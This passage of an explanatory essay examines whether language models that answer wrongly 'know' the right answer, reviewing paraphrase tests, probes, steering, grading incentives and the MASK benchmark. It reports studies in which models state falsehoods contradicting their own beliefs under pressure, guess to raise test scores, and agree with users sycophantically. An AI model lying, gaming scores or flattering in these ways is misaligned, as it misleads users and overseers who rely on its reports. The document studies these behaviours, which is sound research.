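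Pantsar and Fabry have a stronger argument when they ask what these words add. They suggest calling chatbot mistakes "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong", which nobody would mistake for a diagnosis. They worry that people may take "hallucinates" or "confabulates" literally and then trust a chatbot with problems that require human understanding. Their plainer words don't distinguish arbitrary errors from stable ones, but "arbitrary error" does, without implying anything about a mind. Those who prefer "confabulation" would have to show that we can learn something more about the machine from human confabulation, for example that it cannot detect when it lacks an answer.

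### Who is responsible for the mistake?

Several writers suspect that the word "hallucination" benefits AI companies. *Worth Reading* calls it a "marketing masterstroke", because people often aren't responsible for their hallucinations, whereas everyone knows who is responsible for bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry suspect developers like the word because it hides a weakness in their product.

The reader who proposed the known-answer definition had the same worry about "confabulation". They wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they had seen too many attempts to rename something with a bad reputation. To them, saying that AI is "not lying or hallucinating, it's confabulating" could sound like telling people to ignore what they can see. The worry has some basis, since one reason to prefer the word is that it signals a lack of malice.

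But other people can still be at fault when a speaker says something false without knowing it. The dentist who kept leaving hospital to see his patients meant no harm and was not lying, but if a clinic had known about his condition and let him drill teeth, nobody would have accepted his sincerity as the clinic's excuse. A company is in a similar position if it sells a chatbot for legal research knowing that the chatbot invents court cases, whatever the company calls these inventions.

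## Does a language model that answers wrongly hold the right answer?

Under the known-answer definition of "confabulation", a model that names the wrong capital of Paraguay is confabulating only if its weights contain the right one, Asunción, in a form that some question can bring out. A company can be at fault for its chatbot's false answers whether or not the model meets that condition.

A model that gets the answer right on its second try may not have known it on the first. It may have guessed, or the question's new wording may have contained a hint.

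### Asking the same question in other words

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort a model's wrong answers by what happens when they ask again. Each question that the model first gets wrong receives one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: the model gives the right answer to at least one equivalent prompt.
- *Confabulation*: the model never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt.
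- *Expressed uncertainty*: the model never gives the right answer, but expresses doubt at least once.

They count only the first two as hallucinations, which they define as confident errors. "Confident" here means only that the model doesn't say it is unsure.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's and would say so if asked who built it. They fail to notice the mistake rather than deciding to go along with it.

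Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with short answers, without giving them documents or web search. They used AI tools to write 30 paraphrases of each question, and combined these with three instructions, such as to output only the answer, and five settings for how the model picks its tokens. In a second version of the test, they added a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the wrongly answered questions divided.

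| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of these errors meet the first half of the known-answer definition if a semantic illusion means that the model knew the answer. But an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, and one right answer in many tries may be luck. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of guessing the right answer on each try. In 30 independent tries, it will be right at least once about 26% of the time. With 450 independent tries, one for each combination of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings, that rises to about 99%. Real tries aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, but more tries still give it more chances to be right. Kim and colleagues give the number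 of paraphrases behind the shares in the table as ten in one place and 30 in another.

In their tests, Gemma gave the right answer to 17% of the 30 paraphrases for the median semantic illusion, and Llama to 13%, or about five and four out of 30. If the question is who wrote an obscure novel, four right answers are far more than a guesser could expect. But if the question is which ocean something is in, a model that picks one of the five oceans at random will be right about six times in 30, which is better than either median. The label "semantic illusion" therefore covers some facts that a model has clearly stored and some lucky guesses, and the medians don't show how many there are of each.

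Even where luck is unlikely to explain them, these success rates show only weak knowledge. A pupil who gives the right date for a battle when his teacher asks one way and wrong dates when she asks five other ways has some memory of the date, but few teachers would say he knows it.

Hints in the paraphrases are a smaller problem. Kim and colleagues checked for them and also compared the probability of the right answer after each paraphrase with its probability after the original question. The differences centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations.

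The confabulation label has the opposite weakness. Each new paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer to an earlier paraphrase still counts. The researchers therefore point out that the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of answers that the model can't reach. They found that the labels changed little after about ten paraphrases, which suggests that more paraphrases would seldom help, but a different kind of question might. Someone who can't name the capital of Paraguay may still pick it from a list of four cities. It is hard to say whether this is a fair test, since the list contains the answer. One of the error-correction methods that Kim and colleagues tested uses such a list, and they warn that any gain may come from the list itself.

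### What the invitation to express doubt changes

When the researchers invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of expressed uncertainty rose by almost as much. One expression of doubt is enough to change the label, so a model could give a false answer to almost every prompt, say "I don't know" once when the instruction suggested it, and no longer count as confabulating. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models were admitting they had been bluffing.

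The invitation may have revealed that the models could tell they lacked these answers. If so, their earlier confident errors were more like the bluffer's answer than the amnesic patient's. Or the models may just have repeated words from the instruction. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often they also said "I don't know" to questions they could answer. The labels don't show this, because a question with one right answer counts as a semantic illusion however often the model expresses doubt about it.

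In either case, the fall from 36% to 4% doesn't show that the models had the right answers. The share of semantic illusions rose only from 62% to 64%, so the extra instruction brought out few right answers that the other three had missed.

Kim and colleagues offer further evidence that the labels mark a real difference. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on the same questions. Correction methods that rely on measures of uncertainty fixed 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. When models were invited to express doubt, the rates were 30.4% and 2.2%. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations, but corrected only about 20%.

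Part of this gap follows from how the labels work. It isn't surprising that an error that persists through 30 rewordings of the question also resists other attempts to correct it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. The gap shows that the labels predict which errors researchers can correct. When correction fails, the right answer may still be in the weights, so the researchers describe it as "absent or inaccessible".

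Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the reverse of the known-answer sense. In their sense, a model that can produce the right answer under some prompt can't be confabulating, whereas under the known-answer definition only such a model could be. They cite Berlyne and Moscovitch for their choice of word, but their usage doesn't quite fit Moscovitch's patients. One patient, HW, could describe his wedding in some interviews. If he gave a false account of it in another, Moscovitch would call that a confabulation, but under Kim and colleagues' rule it would be a semantic illusion.

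### Small changes that lose the right answer

Researchers can also start with a right answer, rather than an error, and test how easily the model stops giving it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times, after showing them three example questions with right answers. They counted a model as *knowing* an answer if it was right all six times and as *ignorant* of it if it was never right, and they left out everything in between.

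They then put the questions that a model knew into four new settings. The mildest was a request for factual and precise answers, with one example. Another was a request for help in the voice of an invented character. A third told a misspelled story about two students, Alice and Bob, in which Bob was the weaker one and only needed to pass. The harshest showed the model three wrong answers before the question, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. The table gives the share of known questions that the models then got wrong, as a range from the best of the three models to the worst. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are standard question collections.

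| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Invented character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The first row is the most surprising. Mistral 7B, for example, had correctly said that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but it said the Pacific when the prompt asked it to be factual. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The request may not have caused these errors, because the researchers also reduced the number of examples from three to one. But neither change should affect the answer of someone who knows where the Java Trench is.

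The other settings are harder to interpret. A model that has just read three wrong answers may be continuing the pattern, and a model that has read about Bob may be answering as Bob would. These still count as errors despite knowledge, but a reader who saw the whole prompt might find them less strange.

This test is stricter than the one Kim and colleagues use, since one lucky answer isn't enough, but it's a little less strict than "six out of six" suggests. In one of the six tries the model always picked its most probable token, and in the other five the researchers kept the randomness low, so a model would often repeat its most probable guess. A model with no information about which ocean the Java Trench is in, but with a slight bias towards "Indian", may well answer "Indian" all six times.

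Simhi and colleagues checked their division of errors with another instruction, which told the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". Where the model had shown signs of having the right answer, the instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors, depending on the model and setting. Where it had shown none, the instruction corrected only about 1–3%. So a few words can sometimes restore an answer that the model has stored, but they almost never help otherwise. The instruction is worded much like the mildest of the settings that had led to errors, though, so it probably doesn't work by prompting the model to be honest. The models seem to be sensitive to wording in ways that have little to do with its meaning.

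The errors also varied between models. The researchers measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew, which gave about 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.6 for Natural Questions. For errors on questions both models knew, the overlap was only between 0.1 and 0.36. If the questions were misleading, like the one about Moses, different models should have answered more of the same ones wrongly.

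### Confident errors about known facts

A person who can't recall a fact usually becomes hesitant. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do too. They again chose questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them after the story of Alice and Bob or in the voice of a child who needed help with a school project. When the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers agree in meaning.

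The researchers set a cut-off for each measure of certainty at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first version of the paper, between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the cut-off. Models further trained to follow instructions were more certain of their errors. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version, and sometimes slightly more so.

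For Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap between the confident errors in the two settings was 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors, so these errors weren't just noise. The closest human case is the person who misspeaks in the hospital bed, but people don't usually repeat a slip of the tongue when asked again in a different setting.

Some answers counted as errors in studies like this are right answers worded differently. Simhi and colleagues found that requiring an exact match with the expected answer was sometimes too strict, especially for the instruction-trained models. They therefore removed answers that contained synonyms of the right one or shared most of its words, along with some that were doubtful for other reasons. This filtering, which they describe as very harsh, removed between 10% and 45% of the errors. The confident errors they report are those that remained.

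Some of the remaining cases are strong evidence that a model can have the right answer stored and accessible, yet give a wrong one without any sign of doubt. They fit the first part of the known-answer definition better than any amnesic patient does. The second part, that the model chose the wrong answer over the right one, needs separate evidence.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

A model that answers wrongly may still hold the right answer, even if no rewording of the question brings it out. Researchers look for it by training a probe on the model's internal activity. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, did this with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They gave each model a question with a possible answer, recorded the activity in its last layer and trained a probe to predict from it whether the answer was right. They then compared the probe's prediction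 with the model's own. In their example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe correctly rates "no" as more likely.

Other researchers had described such mismatches as lying or deception. Liu and colleagues thought this was too simple, because both the model and the probe can be more or less sure. When the model was confidently wrong, they called the mismatch *confabulation* if the probe was unsure and "deception", in quotation marks, if the probe was confidently right. In a third kind of mismatch, *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe each did better on different questions.

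Sui and colleagues therefore describe this work too broadly when they say it defines confabulation as any mismatch between the output and the probe. In the original definition, the probe has no clear answer either. If anything, that definition ties "confabulation" to missing knowledge and leaves "deception" for cases that look like knowing the truth and saying something else.

"Deception" was common in only one of the three datasets, CREAK, a collection of true and false statements. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all three. The last column gives the accuracy the researchers got by combining the model's probabilities with the probe's.

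| Dataset | Model's own answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions, two options) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true or false statements) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were about as accurate as chance. A model that understood the task and was hiding the truth should have been wrong much more than half the time. GPT-J seems instead to have failed to turn what it had stored into an answer of "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format in each experiment and thought that better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

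The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model received none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on questions paired with their right answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 4.0 percentage points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. The CREAK and SciQ results make it less likely that the original model was concealing anything.

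The combined score on SciQ is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the truth is inside the model and the output distorts it. Adding the model's own answers to the probe's raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%, so the output contained some correct information that the probe had missed.

These models are very old, and neither was a chatbot. But it is still useful to distinguish a low-confidence probe from a high-confidence one, because later researchers have often trained probes to detect errors without showing that the model had the right answer.

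### What later probes find

Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort a model's answers into three groups: right, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong from ignorance. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifier reached 60–70% when the prompt contained three wrong answers and about 50% in the other settings. So the two kinds of error differ somewhat inside the model, but not enough to identify a given error's kind with much confidence.

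For questions that the model knew, a trained classifier could also predict an error from the activity at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Similarly, a person who hears someone hesitate may expect a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The classifier detects a state in which errors are likely, which could arise from a conflict between two stored answers or just from a confusing prompt.

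In the published version of their paper on confident errors, Simhi and colleagues report a probe-based method that handles these errors better than existing methods, most of which rely on uncertainty. If a model gives an output a probability of 0.9 but its internal activity still differs from the activity behind a right answer, that activity contains information that the probability leaves out.

Kim and colleagues found something similar for errors that no rewording could correct. Among the methods that measure uncertainty, those that read it from internal activity detected confabulations best, and did better on them than on semantic illusions. Methods that rely on the model expressing doubt in words did worst, as expected, because a confabulation, as Kim and colleagues define it, contains no such words. The internal methods also corrected more confabulations than the other uncertainty-based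 methods, but still only a few. Most of these results suggest only that a model sometimes contains a sign that its answer may be wrong, which it could have without containing the right answer.

Two other methods, which change how the model uses its internal activity while it produces an answer, corrected a small number of confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods may reach knowledge that no prompt can. If so, the model had stored the right answer in some of the cases the researchers label confabulation. But one of the two is the method that chooses from a list, so its successes may show only that the model can recognise the right answer when it is listed.

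### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe that finds the right answer in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, just as a difference in brain scans doesn't show that people can tell their true memories from their false ones. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about probes in general, and add that a model may use information that a probe fails to find, for example because a simple probe can only detect simple patterns.

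A probe can also score well by picking up on features of the question rather than on what the model knows. Suppose researchers want to detect when a model lacks an answer, and all of their unanswerable questions are about people with unusual names. A probe could get a very good score by recognising unusual names. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a new set of questions, ConfabQA, with a control for features of the prompt that makes it possible to check for this kind of shortcut.

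To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the relevant activity and see whether the answers change. They usually do this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activity while it runs. Any large enough change might disrupt the answers, so they also need to compare the effect with that of random patterns, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does. If the chosen pattern turns wrong answers into right ones and random patterns don't, researchers can reasonably conclude that the model can use what the pattern represents. However, the pattern may have been too weak to affect anything before they strengthened it.

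### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that recognising a name can suppress a model's "can't answer" response even when the model lacks the fact being asked for. Suppose a chemist's name appears hundreds of times in a model's training text, but her birthplace never does. The model names a city when asked where she was born, although it answers "I don't know" to the same question about a made-up person.

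In such a case the model has no right answer to bring out, so rewording the question could make the error look like a semantic illusion only by luck. The model gives a false birthplace because the process that should have led it to abstain has failed, not because it chose that birthplace over the true one. People make a similar mistake when they recognize a face and feel sure they know the person's name, though they usually find out that they don't as soon as they try to say it. A model has to produce the next token anyway, and after "She was born in" the most probable token is the name of a place.

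*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes patterns of internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish known names from unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the main pattern for unknown names in Llama, it more often refused to answer. Llama already refused many questions about unknown names, so they also tested known ones. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the pattern changed what the model did.

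In the same experiments, strengthening the main pattern for known names made the model attend more to the name, meaning that its later calculations used the name more. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names had the opposite effect. A model that uses the name less may also retrieve fewer facts about the person or thing named. If so, the pattern for unknown names might cause a model to refuse a question whose answer it has stored, and a refusal, like a wrong answer, would not reliably show whether the model has the right answer.

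Recognising a name is also a crude guide to whether a model has an answer. A model may know a footballer's club but not his height, so a single signal marking him as "known" would be wrong about his height.

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) define confabulation as a model making up facts about something it doesn't know, so by definition the model lacks the right answer. They collected various types of prompts that lead to such inventions and found directions in the model's internal activity associated with them. Steering along these directions changed the model's behavior with little disruption to the rest of its output.

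This suggests that the inventions are a distinct kind of behaviour with its own internal signs, but it isn't evidence that the model knows the right answer. Steering might stop a model from inventing a biography for someone it knows nothing about, but it can't supply the true one. Under the known-answer definition, nothing that Ardoin and colleagues study is confabulation.

### Ten answers to one question

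The tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times what year a minor composer died. Three answers are 1871, the correct year, and the other seven are each a different wrong year.

The semantic entropy is 1.97 by Farquhar and colleagues' formula, not far below the maximum of 2.30 for ten answers. The seven wrong answers depend on the random choice of tokens, so they are confabulations in Farquhar's sense. They can't be confabulations under Kim and colleagues' rule, because the model has also given the right answer. The question is a semantic illusion if the first answer was one of the seven wrong ones, but doesn't count as an error if it was one of the three right ones. Simhi and colleagues would leave the question out because the model gets it right only some of the time.

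The model probably has the right year stored, though weakly. If it were picking at random from the hundred years of the nineteenth century, only about one in 9,000 sets of ten answers would include the right year three or more times. No wrong year came up twice, so a user could recover the right one by asking ten times and taking the most common answer.

The next table adds three more cases. In all four, the model expresses no doubt. In the last one, it gives the right year every time, but after a small change to the prompt it gives the same wrong year every time.

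| Answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, seven different wrong ones | Confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong | Left out |
| Ten different wrong ones | Confabulation | Confabulation | Ignorance |
| The same wrong one ten times | Not confabulation | Confabulation | Ignorance |
| Always right, then always wrong after a small change | Not confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the changed prompt came first | Error despite knowledge |

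The two definitions of confabulation agree only on the second and fourth rows. The third row could describe a model that learned the wrong year from a misprint on a popular website. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors from confabulation, while Kim and colleagues count this one because no rewording of the question gets the model to give the right year. "Ignorance" is an odd word for this error, since the model has thoroughly learned a false answer.

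The fourth row is the best candidate for the known-answer definition, and neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues would call it confabulation.

A published rate of confabulation can therefore depend as much on the test as on the model. A model set to pick the most probable token every time will give the same answer each time it gets the same question, word for word. The semantic entropy of those answers is zero, so none of them count as confabulation in Farquhar's sense, even if they are wrong.

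## Does a language model ever choose the false answer?

If a model always gives the right year for one prompt, but always gives a wrong year after a small change to that prompt, it has the right answer stored. This fits the known-answer definition only if the model also chose the wrong year over the right one.

### What would show a choice

We usually infer that a person chose a false answer when their answer changes and a motive explains the change. Suppose the patient tells his employer that he is at work, then an hour later tells his sister that he is in hospital. He has a reason to deceive his employer but not his sister. If he had told them both that he was at work, we might suspect amnesia instead.

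The same reasoning suggests three conditions for saying that a model chose the false answer. The model must reliably give the true answer to a neutral question. It must give a false answer when it has a reason to, such as a goal or instruction in the prompt that the false answer would serve. And that reason must explain why the answer changed.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because models also change their answers for no good reason. When Simhi and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to be factual, it changed its answer about the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. If their prompt had contained a motive for saying "Pacific", the same error could have looked like a lie.

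Researchers can test whether a model is choosing a false answer by reversing its motive. Suppose a laptop's battery lasts 10 hours, and a model says so when asked neutrally. If it says 15 hours when told to sell that laptop and 5 hours when told to sell a competitor's, the sales goal explains the false answers much better than confusing wording does.

These conditions don't require the model to be conscious or to deliberate. Someone who thinks choosing requires either could reject even the clearest cases. But they would then have to show that models meet that requirement before calling any of their errors confabulation in the sense of knowing the right answer and giving another.

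### Why grading rewards guesses

Guessing explains many false answers more simply than a wish to deceive does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model scores higher on average by guessing.

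If the test instead takes off one point for each error, the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should abstain. More generally, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* when an error costs *L* points. An examiner who wants answers only from models that are more than *t* confident should set the penalty at

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The table shows the average score for an answer at four levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

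| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

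Under every scoring rule in the table, a model's expected score rises with its chance of being right, so none of the rules rewards withholding an answer the model knows. If a model is 95% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra and gives Sydney a 3% chance, answering "Sydney" has a lower expected score than answering "Canberra", whatever the penalty for errors. The grading therefore encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but gives it no reason to choose a false answer over one it knows is right, as in the known-answer definition.

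Language models grade many tests and sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. If a grader scored a particular falsehood higher than the truth, training a model on those scores could teach it to choose the falsehood.

Models also start guessing before they take any such tests. In the first stage of training, a model's score depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, it scores best on average by spreading probability over all the possible dates. When a user later asks for the birthday, the sampling step picks one of those dates.

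Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. After the first stage of training, the share of these facts that a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true. The result applies even if the training text contains no errors.

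The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed a reason to hide the date, and the three different answers look more like random picks from a range of possible dates.

### Does a model choose to guess?

A model without the right answer may still have a choice between making one up and saying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions affect this choice by giving two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA collection. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then asked them again with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure.

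| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining when told to guess. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9. If its answers to the questions it had already been answering stayed about the same, only about 9% of the new answers were right. So GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer, rather than holding back answers it knew.

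The results also show how a test can favour guessing. When the prompt doesn't mention scoring, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each error took one point off, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

GPT-5-mini's switch from abstaining to guessing meets a weaker version of the conditions for choice, because the instruction gives it a reason to answer and explains the change. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an invitation to say "I don't know" had the opposite effect, reducing confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors. But guessing because the questioner asked for a guess isn't deception.

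A model that guesses to raise its score should abstain when guessing would lower that score on average. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four more powerful models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, by telling them how the test would score errors and abstentions. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not enough. At settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

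The most likely explanation is that the models overestimated their chances of being right. If so, they were more like a patient who doesn't notice a gap in his memory than a pupil who knows he is bluffing. Or training may have given them a habit of answering that the instructions only partly overcame. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining works only to the extent that a model can tell it is uncertain.

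The same paper tests whether grading could discourage developers from fixing the problem. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models scored better with a consistency check than without one, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the models used the check to pick the better of two answers.

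These results support the claim that accuracy scores create a bad incentive, but they don't show how much of models' guessing today comes from it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how much an error would matter. A model that abstains correctly when the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers may still guess in an ordinary conversation.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

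Training can explain where a habit came from without settling whether acting on it is a choice. Years of exams may have taught a pupil to fill in every blank, but if he would stop as soon as a teacher announced a penalty for wrong answers, he is still choosing to guess. GPT-5-mini seems to have some of this control. But it controls whether to answer at all, and if it doesn't know the right answer, it can't choose a wrong one over it.

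### Contradicting a belief under pressure

Tests that give a model a reason to say something it otherwise denies provide better evidence that it is choosing a falsehood. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 such tests. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal.

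The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it's a yes-or-no question. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact, and they don't count any of its output under pressure as a lie.

A second language model reads the answers and records what each one claims. If a claim the tested model makes under pressure contradicts its belief, the researchers count it as a lie. They record evasive answers separately. When people labelled 150 examples, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

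| Model | Developer | Share of tests in which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 63.0% |

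None of these models was clearly honest in more than 46% of the tests, because they also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. They all date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

Ignorance doesn't explain these false statements well. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87), so they should have made fewer false statements if missing knowledge were the cause. Instead, they were less honest on average (correlation −0.60).

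MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. A model could therefore lie by saying something true that it believes is false, like Sartre's prisoner. The known-answer definition also requires the belief to be correct. The most capable models usually had correct beliefs in more than 70% of the tests, so many of their lies probably meet this requirement.

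Confusing wording could account for some of the results. MASK compares pressure prompts with neutral questions, rather than with equally complicated prompts that give no motive to lie. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, changes to the prompt led small models to answer wrongly on between 4% and 24% of the questions whose answers they knew. MASK's rates are higher, even though most of its models are much more capable, so wording alone probably doesn't explain most of them.

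It is harder to say whether the models intend to deceive. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the situations and did not test for it separately. They left out silly requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and avoided placeholder names like "John Doe" that might make a prompt look like a test. But even in a realistic situation, the model may not be trying to make anyone believe its statement.

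The kind of pressure also matters. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds in MASK. In one, the user asks the model to produce misinformation. In another, the user asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In both, the user has largely chosen the falsehood, and the model is doing what it was asked, like a participant in a forced confabulation experiment.

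Other cases are closer to ordinary lying. In some tests, the system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see, gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The model doesn't have to recall the truth, because the prompt contains it. The instruction doesn't make the story honest, just as an employee who misleads a customer on the boss's orders is still lying, at least if he could have refused. Models do sometimes stay honest or avoid answering under pressure.

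Other tests check whether a model defends a falsehood it has already produced. Such a defense resembles HW's story about adopting his children, except that HW apparently believed the claim he was defending. If a model gives the true answer to neutral questions but defends the false one under pressure, there is much stronger evidence that it is choosing the false answer.

Ren and colleagues also found that models admitted to lying when asked afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can read its earlier statement and notice that it conflicts with what it knows. A person reading the same conversation could do this too, without knowing why the model had made the statement.

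### Agreeing with the user

A model may also say something false because a user wants to hear it. Researchers call this sycophancy, and earlier studies found that models often change their answers when users object. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the model agrees. The model had just given the right answer, and it seems to have changed it to agree with the user.

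But the model's belief may have changed. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) studied how four models respond to opposing evidence about 12 health claims. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale. It then wrote a claim opposing its own position, which the researchers presented to it as a finding from a source. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

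They measured how easily the models gave way by dividing the change in rating by the strength of the challenge. To get the strength, they scored the source and the evidence from 1 to 4 and multiplied the two scores. If a Reddit user's pilot study moves a model one point towards the counter-claim, the result is 1. If it takes the World Health Organization and a large trial to move the model that far, the result is 1/16.

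The models barely changed their positions on clearly false claims. Their average change ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B, and none reversed its position. They changed more on exaggerated claims and on reasonable claims worded too absolutely. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source could still produce a larger change.

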